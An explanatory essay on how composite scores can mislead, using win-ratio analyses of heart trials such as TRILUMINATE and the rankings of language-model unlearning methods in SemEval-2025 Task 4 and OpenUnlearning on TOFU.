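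The method compares every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group. For each pair, the statistician looks first at the gravest outcome, over the period for which both patients were in the trial. If one died earlier, or died while the other survived, the comparison is over. Only if the two are tied does the statistician move down to the next outcome. With *W* wins for the new treatment, *L* losses and *T* ties,

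win ratio = *W* / *L*

win difference = (*W* − *L*) / (*W* + *L* + *T*)

A small example trial follows four treated patients (T1 to T4) and four controls (C1 to C4) for a year. Its outcomes, in order of priority, are death, hospital admission and a clear gain in quality of life.

- T1 dies in month 6. T2 goes into hospital in month 4 and has no gain in quality of life. T3 and T4 have no events and feel clearly better.
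- C1 dies in month 9. C2 goes into hospital in month 2 and has no gain. C3 has no events and feels clearly better. C4 has no events and no gain.

The table shows the result of each of the 16 comparisons for the treated patient, and the outcome that decided it.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | loss, death | loss, death | loss, death | loss, death |
| T2 | win, death | win, admission | loss, admission | loss, admission |
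| T3 | win, death | win, admission | tie | win, quality of life |
| T4 | win, death | win, admission | tie | win, quality of life |

There are eight wins, six losses and two ties, so the win ratio is 8/6, or 1.33, and the win difference is 2/16, or 12.5%. The treatment's whole advantage comes from quality of life. Deaths account for three wins and four losses, and admissions for three wins and two losses, so the groups are level at six each on events alone.

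The order applies only within a pair. Every win then counts the same, so T3's win over C4 on quality of life cancels out T1's loss to C1 for dying sooner. The size of a win doesn't matter either. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) observe in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* that a patient who outlives the other by one day wins outright. The win ratio therefore still gives each outcome a weight, which depends on how many pairs that outcome decides. An ordered comparison of AI models would do the same.

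The win ratio works well when the most serious outcome is common. PARTNER tested a new, catheter-based way of replacing a heart valve in 358 patients too ill for surgery, 144 of whom died. The win ratio was 1.87 (1.35 to 2.54), and deaths contributed 18.6 points of the 26.8-point win difference. The analysis included 61 deaths that followed a hospital admission, which a time-to-first-event analysis would have left out.

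Desirability of outcome ranking, which Evans and colleagues proposed in 2015, is closely related to the win ratio. Investigators first sort patients into ordered categories that reflect both benefits and harms, such as alive without complications, alive with one, alive with several, and dead. They then estimate the probability that a treated patient ends up in a better category than a control patient, counting ties as half. In the win ratio, no number of lesser events can outweigh a graver one. Reed and Gouda see the ranking as a step towards relaxing that rule, because investigators can define a category by a patient's whole experience. Investigators still have to persuade others that the categories are in the right order.

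### TRILUMINATE: a win on quality of life

The tricuspid valve separates the two right-hand chambers of the heart. In TRILUMINATE, 350 patients with a badly leaking tricuspid valve received either a repair clip, inserted through a vein, or drug treatment alone. The trial ranked death or valve surgery first, then hospital admission for heart failure, then a gain of at least 15 points within a year on the KCCQ, a quality-of-life questionnaire. The win ratio was 1.48 (1.06 to 2.13), which met the trial's main goal. The first two columns below give Ajufo and colleagues' counts for the 30,625 pairs, and the other columns are calculated from those counts.

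| Deciding outcome | Wins for the clip | Losses | Win ratio | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 | 1.09 | +0.8% |
| Admission for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 | 0.68 | −3.0% |
| Quality of life | 6,516 | 2,128 | 3.06 | +14.3% |
| All | 11,348 | 7,643 | 1.48 | +12.1% |

Another 11,634 pairs, or 38%, were tied on every outcome. With quality of life removed, the clip has 4,832 wins and 5,515 losses, a win ratio of 0.88. The trial's first year therefore gave no evidence that the clip prevented deaths or admissions, although both ranked above quality of life.

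Quality of life could dominate the result because about two-thirds of the pairs were still tied after the first two outcomes. A pair stays tied on events if neither patient has one, so the share of such pairs is roughly the event-free share of one group multiplied by that of the other. If 81% of patients in each group have no event, 66% of pairs reach the last outcome, and this rises to 90% of pairs if 95% of patients have no event. The result therefore depends more on the least serious outcome when fewer patients have events.

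The result also depends on how the lowest-ranked outcome is scored. TRILUMINATE counted only whether patients met a 15-point threshold, which left many pairs tied. EMPULSE, a trial of empagliflozin in 530 patients with acute heart failure, compared changes in questionnaire scores and counted any gap of at least five points as a win or a loss. Deaths and heart failure events left 69.5% of its pairs tied. The questionnaire then settled 63% of all pairs, leaving 6.4% tied. The EMPULSE result is still easier to trust, because deaths (11 against 22) and heart failure events also favoured the drug, and the control group took a placebo.

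TRILUMINATE had no sham procedure, so patients knew whether they had received the clip, and some may have felt better, or reported feeling better, because they expected to. Ajufo and colleagues suspect a strong placebo effect, since the two groups did not differ in how far patients could walk in six minutes or in their doses of diuretics, the drugs that remove excess fluid.

Other evidence suggests that the benefit was at least partly real. *Reframing tricuspid regurgitation in Europe* reports that after two years the valve leak was moderate or less in 84% of clip patients and 8% of controls. Over those two years, clip patients in the full trial of 572 had 0.19 admissions for heart failure a year, against 0.26 in the control group (p = 0.02), though deaths still did not differ significantly. Doctors deciding on admission also knew who had the clip, so the admissions result is not free of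 bias either. The questionnaire is a reasonable measure of how ill these patients are. *Sex differences and gender-related disparities in transcatheter tricuspid edge-to-edge repair* describes a study of 2,693 patients in which scores changed little while patients were stable, and lower scores went with more deaths and admissions.

Feeling better matters a great deal to people with severe symptoms, and a trial can reasonably aim for that. But it would be a mistake to treat a positive result on a composite outcome that ranks death first as evidence about death. *Transcatheter Tricuspid Valve Clinical Trials* more usefully reports the results separately. Quality-of-life scores rose by at least 15 points in 50% of patients with the clip and 26% of those on drugs alone, while deaths and admissions did not differ between the groups.

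Investigators have to report wins, losses and ties for each outcome to reveal a result like this. Pocock and colleagues and Ajufo and colleagues both recommend this breakdown, but they disagree about how to summarise the ties. Ajufo and colleagues prefer the win odds, which add half the ties to each side, (*W* + *T*/2) / (*L* + *T*/2), and reduce TRILUMINATE's result from a win ratio of 1.48 to win odds of 1.28. Pocock and colleagues think the win odds give little insight and prefer the win difference. The win difference is more useful here because it splits exactly into a contribution from each outcome. Either is better than the win ratio alone. Three wins, two losses and 95 ties give a win ratio of 1.5, but a win difference of only 1% and win odds of 1.02.

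Investigators also need to analyze each outcome conventionally, because a win ratio cannot show how many deaths a treatment prevented. They should then recalculate the win ratio without the lowest-ranked or least reliable outcome. In ATTRibute-CM, a trial in a rare heart muscle disease, a blood marker contributed most to the win ratio of 1.8, but the ratio was still 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) when only deaths and cardiovascular admissions were counted.

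The date on which investigators fix the list of outcomes also matters. DAPA-MI gave dapagliflozin or a placebo to 4,017 people after a heart attack. There were too few deaths and admissions for the planned analysis, so the investigators, who had not seen results by treatment group, replaced it with an ordered list of seven outcomes that ended with weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34 (1.20 to 1.50). The original composite, cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure, had a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.64 to 1.40). Weight loss contributed almost five points to the win difference, while each of the first four outcomes, which included death and heart attack, contributed 0.3 points or less in either direction.

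## A competition that a broken model would have won: SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. In Task 4 of the 2025 round, entrants had to make a language model forget certain documents without damaging the rest of its knowledge. The organisers, Ramakrishna and colleagues, received more than 100 submissions from 26 teams and ranked them by a composite score. On the larger of two models, the entry with the highest composite score did little better than guessing on a test of general knowledge. It would have won if the organisers had not required a minimum score on that test.

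### The documents and the score

The organisers trained two versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, until both could recite 1,387 documents. Entrants then had to remove about half of these documents from the models. The set included 393 short stories written by another language model. Copyright is a common reason for unlearning, but Ramakrishna and colleagues thought real novels were a poor test, because a model can also learn the plot of a Harry Potter book from Wikipedia and social media. Another 405 documents were invented biographies with phone numbers, addresses and US Social Security numbers from a range that cannot belong to a real person. The remaining 589 were real biographies from Wikipedia that were already in OLMo's original training data.

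Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on documents the teams had not seen. An unlearning program needs the text it has to remove, but a team with the final documents could have cheated by training a fresh copy of OLMo on only the ones to be kept.

The final score is

(task aggregate + membership inference score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

The task aggregate covers 12 tests. For each kind of document, the model completes partial documents and answers questions about them, once for the forget set and once for the retain set. The organisers reverse the results on the forget set, so that a higher number is always better, and take the harmonic mean of all 12.

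The organizers added the membership inference score because a model can fail these tests and still retain traces of the documents. The attack compares the probability the model assigns to the real biographies it had to forget with the probability it assigns to similar ones it never saw. The attack's AUC is the chance that it correctly picks the forgotten biography from a pair containing one of each, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. It falls whether the model assigns the forgotten text a higher or a lower probability than unseen text, because either difference helps an attacker identify what was forgotten.

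MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects with four options per question. The organisers included it as a general measure of usefulness.

The two kinds of mean have opposing effects. Within the task aggregate, one bad result lowers the score sharply. The team Mr. Snuffleupagus scored 0.145 on its worst test, and its aggregate was 0.387, whereas an arithmetic mean would have given it 0.557. But in the final score, a team with a zero on the whole aggregate loses at most a third of the points.

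The organisers also published the 12 separate results for the top five teams, so readers can check the aggregates. Three of the five aggregates match. The results listed for ZJUKLAB give 0.834, which is YNU's aggregate, and those listed for YNU give 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's, so the two rows were almost certainly swapped.

### Results on the 7B model

The official winner was AILS-NTUA, a team from Athens. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) used gradient difference on 32 forget examples at a time and mixed seven retain examples with each one. SHA256, a team of two from Texas A&M University, had a higher score. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) looked for the layers that store personal facts. They disrupted the name in a question about someone's Social Security number, then restored the model's internal activity layer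 by layer to see where the right answer came back. This pointed to the first few layers, so they changed only those.

The table gives the published components, the official formula and two alternatives. Gradient ascent is one of the organisers' own baselines.

| Entry | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Official mean | Harmonic mean | Mean with MMLU corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
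| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.518 | 0.630 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.644 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.125 | 0.429 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.281 | 0.407 |
| Gradient ascent (baseline) | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 | 0 | 0.312 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 | 0.268 |

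The original model's MMLU accuracy was 0.494, which is 0.244 above the 0.25 expected from guessing. AILS-NTUA kept 79% of that margin and SHA256 kept 10%. SHA256 still has the higher overall score because it scored 0.137 higher than AILS-NTUA on the task aggregate and 0.047 higher on membership inference, which together slightly exceed its 0.168 deficit on MMLU. If MMLU had counted for 36% of the score instead of a third, with the rest split equally, AILS-NTUA would have been ahead without any floor.

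MMLU also has less influence than its weight suggests. The other two components can range from 0 to 1, but a model that falls from 0.494 to guessing loses only 0.244 on MMLU, or 0.08 in the final score. Correcting for chance puts AILS-NTUA ahead of SHA256 by 0.013, because even an undamaged model then gets only 0.325 for capability. If the original model's accuracy counted as 1 and guessing as 0, the final scores would be 0.82 for AILS-NTUA and 0.65 for SHA256. The harmonic mean also separates the two systems clearly, but it moves Mr. Snuffleupagus above ZJUKLAB and YNU, whose membership inference scores are very low.

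The 0.005 gap in official score is too small to show that SHA256 reliably did better. When Premptis and colleagues repeated their best configuration with three random seeds, the final score varied by about ±0.017. The official formula gave nearly the same score to a model with most of its general knowledge and one with almost none.

SHA256's model could still recite most of the documents it was meant to keep, since a task aggregate of 0.964 is possible only if all 12 results are above about 0.69. Agrawal and Huang suspect overfitting, because the final dataset was about twice the size of the public one. In their tests on the public data, all four variants stayed above the floor, with MMLU accuracies between 0.391 and 0.477.

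Gradient ascent is the clearer case of a ruined model. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests with the same method, the 7B model lost the retain documents along with the forget documents, which explains the aggregate of zero. The membership inference score is high because the ruined model finds all text equally improbable, so an attacker can't tell which texts it was trained on. Without a floor, this baseline would have finished ahead of Mr. Snuffleupagus, the team that officially placed fourth.

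### What a perfect result would look like

In the formula, 1 is the ideal for both the task aggregate and membership inference, but a model that had never seen the forget set would not score 1. The organisers had no retrained reference model because retraining cost too much, but Premptis and colleagues made an approximate one by training the ordinary OLMo on only the retain documents. That model scored 0.844 on the task aggregate and 0.898 on membership inference.

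The reference score fell short of 1 because some of the "forgotten" answers can be guessed. The invented biographies all follow the same pattern, so a completion with the wrong details still overlaps heavily with the original. Every email address is the person's name followed by the same domain, so one in five questions about these people is easy to guess. SHA256's 0.964 is further from the reference than AILS-NTUA's 0.827, and part of its lead came from removing more than unlearning should. The reference is only a rough guide, though, because the ordinary OLMo had already seen the Wikipedia biographies and the team measured it on public data.

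A low membership inference score is also hard to interpret. ZJUKLAB beat AILS-NTUA on the task aggregate and on MMLU, but finished 0.22 behind entirely because of its membership inference score of 0.048. Ramakrishna and colleagues took this as a sign that the model still contained some of the information. But a score of 0.048 can come from an AUC of 0.976, which would mean too little forgetting, or from one of 0.024, which would mean too much.

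*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes merging two models, one that had forgotten too much (AUC 0.022) and one that had forgotten too little (0.818). On the team's own data, the merged model had an almost perfect AUC of 0.501 and a final score of 0.806. The final score fell to 0.487 in the competition, which the paper suggests differences between the datasets may explain. That explanation is uncertain, but publishing the competition AUC would at least have shown whether the model had forgotten too much or too little. AILS-NTUA's results were also sensitive to the training setup. In that team's tests, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.29 when they trained for seven passes over each group of examples instead of four.

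### The floor at 0.371

The organisers set their 75% floor to exclude models ruined by methods such as gradient ascent. For the 7B model, the floor was an MMLU accuracy of 0.371, and it was the only part of the scoring that excluded SHA256.

The floor is more lenient than it seems, because a model that scores 0.371 has kept three quarters of its accuracy but only half of its advantage over guessing. Requiring models to keep three quarters of that advantage would be stricter.

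In the organisers' plot of all the 7B entries, the MMLU results form two clusters, one on each side of the floor, with most entries above it. The organisers interpret this as deliberate tuning, with teams stopping unlearning before accuracy fell too far. That is plausible, since the teams knew the rule and could run MMLU themselves. But the selection procedure could produce a similar pattern without any tuning. Each team could submit up to five programs, and the organisers ranked the best one that kept enough capability, so a team with one program above the floor and four below would appear above it.

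The top five official entries also stayed at least 0.065 above the MMLU floor, with accuracies from 0.436 to 0.485. Teams may have left this margin because they could not test on the final documents, and SHA256's drop shows that they had reason to. The floor was meant to encourage teams to stop before badly damaging the model, so stopping early is a problem only if they protect MMLU accuracy while the model gets worse in ways that MMLU doesn't measure.

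### No floor on the 1B model

The organisers set no accuracy floor for the smaller model because it scored close to chance on MMLU before any unlearning. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a research institute's blog about a different competition, also reports that MMLU gives essentially random results for small models.

| 1B entry | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
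| AILS-NTUA | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 | 0.688 |
| SHA256 | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.243 | 0.652 |
| Atyaephyra | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.586 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.915 | 0.292 | 0.243 | 0.483 |

SHA256 came second here with the method that had disqualified it on the larger model. The five MMLU results differ by at most 0.008, which changes the final score by less than 0.003, so MMLU had practically no effect on the order even though it makes up a third of the formula. That left the retain documents as the only check on capability.

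Agrawal and Huang report that their 1B model kept 88% of its original MMLU accuracy of about 0.27. A model that guessed every answer at random would have kept about 93%.

MMLU accuracy also didn't help teams that used the final score to choose their settings. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tried their method on all 14 sets of three neighbouring layers in the 1B model. MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.229 and 0.265, while the membership inference score ranged from 0.062 to 0.835. They chose the layers with the highest final score, which also had the highest membership inference score.

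Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tested dozens of configurations on the 1B model. The highest final score, 0.550, came from training only on the forget set, which left MMLU accuracy at 0.229. The rules would have allowed this version, but the team discarded it and similar ones because such a loss in accuracy went against the organisers' criteria. They preferred a version with a final score of 0.421 and MMLU accuracy of 0.275. The 0.550 would have been enough for fourth place on the 1B model if it had held up on the final documents.

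Four of Sun and Li's configurations scored 0.229, and the same score appears once in Dosajh and Sanghi's results. Models that guessed at random on thousands of questions would rarely agree to three decimal places. More likely, these models all chose the same letter for every question, which would make 0.229 the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Two of the organisers' 7B baselines also share a score, 0.269. If the explanation is the same, SHA256's 0.275 on the 7B model was hardly better than always choosing one letter.

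### Where is the Eiffel Tower?

A model can pass the MMLU floor and still be unfit for use. Xu and colleagues asked their second-placed 7B model which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and it output "6 6 6 6" and so on. They then wrote 50 common-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 after it. Its MMLU accuracy stayed close to the original 0.494, at 0.480 in their own tests and 0.471 in the competition. It could still give the date of birth of an invented person from the retain set.

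The training probably caused this. Unlearning penalises the model for giving the right answer to a question about the forget set, but doesn't teach it what to say instead. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeating a character is an easy way to avoid the penalty, and that the model repeats digits because the invented biographies are full of them. It then started doing the same on other questions.

MMLU can miss this because evaluators usually score it by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. If the right letter is still the most probable of the four, the model gets the point, even if it would write "6 6 6" when asked to answer in its own words. MMLU questions also look quite unlike the short, open questions in the forget set. The Eiffel Tower question looks much like them, and Xu and colleagues deliberately based their 50 questions on the same patterns. The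 fall to 0.35 therefore probably overstates the damage to the model's general knowledge, but the damage still matters because people do ask chatbots short, open questions.

AILS-NTUA's winning model had the same fault. Ramakrishna and colleagues mention reports of "garbage tokens with specific prompts". Premptis and colleagues say more openly that their model answered most general queries with repetitive output, typically the number 10 over and over. It sometimes began doing this even in the middle of a document from the retain set. On the forget set, such output improves the score, because a string of tens overlaps less with the original text than a fluent wrong answer would.

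The team also found that updating the model after every example avoided most of the problem. This version wrote coherent text in nearly all the cases where the submitted one had failed, and its MMLU accuracy rose to 0.519. However, it ran too slowly for the competition's one-hour limit. It also scores lower under the official formula, at 0.695 against an average of 0.751 for the team's best configuration of the faster method, because its membership inference score was lower (0.674 against 0.951).

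## How dropping one component reversed a ranking: OpenUnlearning

OpenUnlearning is a free software library for testing unlearning methods on language models. Its developers, Dorna and colleagues, used it in 2025 to rank eight methods by a composite score of memorization, privacy and utility. An appendix ranks them again without the privacy component, and the method in last place moves to first.

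### TOFU and its original scores

Both rankings use TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all 4,000 answers and then has to forget those about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them from other training data. Evaluators can repeat this short training without the authors to be forgotten to make a retrained reference model, which SemEval's organisers didn't have.

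TOFU's harm-removal score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with this reference. For each question in the forget set, evaluators calculate each model's truth ratio from the probabilities it gives to a reworded correct answer and to similar wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value, so the best possible score is 1.

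Model utility, the retained-capability score, is the harmonic mean of nine results, from three metrics applied to each of three groups of questions. The groups cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. The metrics are the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the truth ratio.

### A p-value as a measure of degree

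A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. For each of TOFU's forget sets, the table shows the forget quality that the same gap would produce and the largest gap that would still give a p-value above 0.05, the usual significance threshold.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality for a gap of 15 points | Largest gap with p above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
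| 2 (1%) | 40 | 0.77 | 30 points |
| 10 (5%) | 200 | 0.02 | 13.5 points |
| 20 (10%) | 400 | 0.0002 | 9.5 points |

This makes published results hard to interpret. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set for its method, ULD, and describes this as close to the upper bound of 1. With 40 questions, 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports only 0.002 for its best method on an 8B model. With 400 questions, that corresponds to a gap of 13 points. The scores differ by a factor of more than 400, but the gaps differ by only 3 points.

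A high p-value also doesn't show that two models behave alike. As in EXCEL, finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing non-inferiority against a margin set in advance. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, tested a 3B model that had not unlearned anything. Its forget quality was about 10⁻²⁷ on the 10% set but 0.014 on the 1% set, not far below the threshold. They found that most methods passed on the 1% set, and attributed this to only two authors having to be removed, which is an easier task. The small number of questions probably also made passing easier.

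Directly measuring the distance between each unlearned model and the retrained model can give a different ranking. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of their truth ratios. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. These are its results for a 7B model and the 5% forget set. EASE is the paper's own method, which corrects the model's output probabilities as it generates text.

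| Method | Forget quality (higher is better) | Divergence from retrained model (lower is better) | 95% interval for divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.268 | 0.164 to 0.610 |
| EASE | 0.92 | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.078 |
| ULD | 0.73 | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.132 |

SimNPO has the best forget quality, but its divergence from the retrained model is clearly the largest. This is probably because forget quality is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures only the widest gap between two cumulative distributions and is weak at detecting differences among extreme values. The divergence is very sensitive to those values.

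### Eight methods, two rankings

OpenUnlearning's leaderboard uses TOFU's questions but not forget quality. Its memorization component combines four measures, which Dorna and colleagues selected after testing the measures themselves:

- how much of the answer the model has to see before it can complete the rest
- how many words or parts of words it predicts correctly
- how probable it finds a reworded correct answer
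- how strongly it prefers the correct answer to a wrong one

OpenUnlearning calculates the memorization score by subtracting each result from 1 and taking the harmonic mean, so a high score means that little memory remains. The privacy component uses four membership inference attacks and measures how closely the results match those for the retrained model. Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a test for gibberish in answers to questions about the forgotten authors, both relative to the original model.

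The ranking procedure follows SemEval's, but the final score is a harmonic mean. The table shows the published figures.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
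| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GradDiff (gradient difference), NPO and SimNPO all make the forgotten answers less probable, but the penalty in NPO and SimNPO weakens as an answer becomes improbable. The two Idk methods teach the model to say "I don't know", and AltPO teaches it made-up alternative answers.

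The components reproduce the published scores for all eight methods, apart from rounding. With privacy, the calculations for the leader and for last place are

SimNPO: 3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 0.53

GradDiff: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79) = 0.009

Without the privacy component, GradDiff's score is 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 0.87, and SimNPO falls to sixth place. The reversal can't be due to chance variation between experiments, because both rankings use the same models and measurements.

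The type of mean also affects the ranking. An arithmetic mean of the three components would put GradDiff second with 0.59, behind SimNPO with 0.65, even though GradDiff's privacy score is almost zero.

SimNPO's lead over RMU is only about 0.005, and the leaderboard gives no margins of error. But SimNPO kept all of its utility, whereas RMU lost 39%. Elsewhere in the paper, Dorna and colleagues exclude models that have lost more than 20% of their utility, because nobody could use them in practice. They don't apply this limit to the leaderboard. Applying it to the utility scores in the table would have removed RMU and, narrowly, UNDIAL and GradDiff.

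### Forgetting too much

GradDiff has a near-perfect memorization score of 0.97, but its privacy score of 0.003 is far worse than the original model's 0.10. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO also score below the original, so half of the methods did worse on privacy than no unlearning.

As in SemEval, membership inference can detect too much unlearning as well as too little. After too much unlearning with gradient difference, the model assigns the forgotten answers much lower probability than similar text it was never trained on, so anyone who has the text can tell that the model was trained on it and later made to forget it. Dorna and colleagues call this over-unlearning and conclude that developers need to stop once the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the data.

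The memorization formula suggests how far GradDiff went past that point. A harmonic mean of 0.97 is possible only if all four parts are at least about 0.87, so the truth ratio can be at most about 0.13. The truth ratio here is the correct answer's share of the combined probability of a correct and a wrong answer. A model with no information about which answer is right would give the two similar probabilities. On average, GradDiff's model gives the wrong answer at least roughly seven times the probability of the correct one, and it can do that consistently only if it still carries information about which answer is right.

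Over-unlearning can also make the output useless. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, most of the rival methods' answers about the forgotten authors were nonsense, so they overlapped much less with the correct answers than the retrained model's did.

Whether privacy belongs in the score depends on why the developer wants to remove information from the model. If a person has asked for their data to be deleted, a sign that the model once contained it is itself a leak. If the aim is to remove knowledge of how to make a pathogen, it hardly matters that an outsider can tell the model once contained it. TOFU's purpose is to protect private data, so the ranking that includes privacy suits it better.

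### The ideal model scores 0.58

The retrained reference model is the ideal result by definition, but it scores only 0.58 when privacy is included. Its privacy and utility scores are almost perfect, but its memorization score is 0.31, because a model can predict much of an answer without knowing the author. Koh and colleagues give the example of a question about Aysha Al-Hashim's main genre. The answer repeats her name and the question's wording, so only its last two words, "Love Inspired", are new. Even for such informative words, their retrained 1B model gave the correct text an average probability of about 0.4.

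When the score includes privacy, no method beats the reference, a model that never saw the data. Without privacy, the reference scores 0.47, the harmonic mean of its remaining components (0.31 and 0.99), and six of the eight methods beat it. The table gives the reference 0.58, which four methods exceed, but that figure is almost certainly a copying error. A developer who optimises the score without privacy has a reason to continue unlearning after the model already matches the reference, which is the ideal.

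The memorization component always rewards more forgetting, even past the reference model's 0.31. Evaluators could instead score how close each method comes to the reference, by dividing the smaller of their two memorization scores by the larger. SimNPO would then get 0.97 and GradDiff 0.32. The harmonic mean of this score and utility would be 0.98 for SimNPO and 0.46 for GradDiff, ranking them first and seventh without any privacy component. The privacy component therefore partly makes up for a memorization score that rewards too much forgetting. Both the privacy component and the closeness score need a retrained model, which developers of large commercial models don't have.

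### Tuned on two components, ranked on three

Every unlearning method has settings, such as how fast the model learns and how much weight the retain set gets. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials per method, though the settings they list give only 24 combinations for SimNPO and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. For each method, they chose the version with the highest harmonic mean of memorization and utility, then added privacy to the score when ranking the chosen versions.

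OpenUnlearning left privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires a retrained model and comparable unseen data, which a developer wouldn't normally have. This is reasonable, and it makes the leaderboard a realistic test of tuning without a reference, but the leaderboard doesn't show what each method can achieve. The tuning favoured the versions of GradDiff that forgot the most among those that preserved utility. One of the rejected versions may have had a much better privacy score.

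The same procedure casts doubt on Dorna and colleagues' explanation for SimNPO's success. They credit it with avoiding over-unlearning, since its memorization score of 0.32 is very close to the ideal of 0.31. But the tuning would have selected any version that forgot more at the same utility, so SimNPO probably stopped near the ideal because none of the tested settings produced one.

Other results support this interpretation. In Cong and colleagues' tests, SimNPO forgot too much on a 7B model, with a memorization score of 0.65 to 0.67 compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the retrained model (a higher score means more forgetting). It forgot too little on an 8B model, scoring 0.18 to 0.25 compared with the retrained model's 0.53 to 0.57. GradDiff, the extreme case of over-unlearning in OpenUnlearning, forgot too little on both models.

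### Results depend on the starting model

A number called a seed controls the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers usually train one model and run each unlearning method on it several times with different seeds. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can mislead, because much of the variation comes from the starting model.

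If researchers train *I* starting models and run the unlearning method *J* times on each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / *J*) / *I*

where σ²_train is the variance due to the starting model and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning run. Extra unlearning runs reduce only the second term. With a single starting model, the variance can never fall below σ²_train.

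To estimate these variances, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran each method ten times on each classifier. For UNSIR, a method for removing a whole class of images, differences between starting models contributed an average variance of 38.6 to accuracy on the forgotten class, and differences between unlearning runs contributed 22.9. The average of ten runs on one starting model therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for one run on each of ten starting models.

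The problem is worse for methods that involve no randomness of their own. A corrected version of SSD, which weakens the parts of the network most important for the forget set, always gives the same result from the same starting model, so rerunning it from one model makes it look perfectly stable. Across different starting models, however, its accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points, while some other methods hardly varied.

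Lanyon and colleagues also ran OpenUnlearning's code on TOFU's 1% forget set with five 1B starting models. For some methods, including gradient ascent, individual results covered nearly the full range of possible values for both forget quality and model utility. Five models are too few to estimate the variation well, and forget quality is erratic with only 40 questions. But the experiment gives good reason to treat SimNPO and RMU as tied on the leaderboard. Training a new 1B starting model took only about ten minutes, so it would be practical to repeat the experiment with more models.

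### Which scores researchers still use

Three papers from 2026 still use TOFU's original scores, but none uses OpenUnlearning's three-part score. Cong and colleagues report forget quality and model utility next to what they call the overall OpenUnlearning score, which is the harmonic mean of memorization and utility and leaves out privacy. They thus use the benchmark's name for the version from the appendix, in which GradDiff came first.

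It still allows methods to score higher than the retrained model, which is the ideal. On the 7B model and the 1% forget set, EASE scores 0.67 and the retrained model 0.64. Across the paper's six main comparisons, EASE is ahead of the retrained model twice, level twice and behind twice. Cong and colleagues leave the retrained model out of the ranking but print its scores, so readers can at least see when a method beats it.

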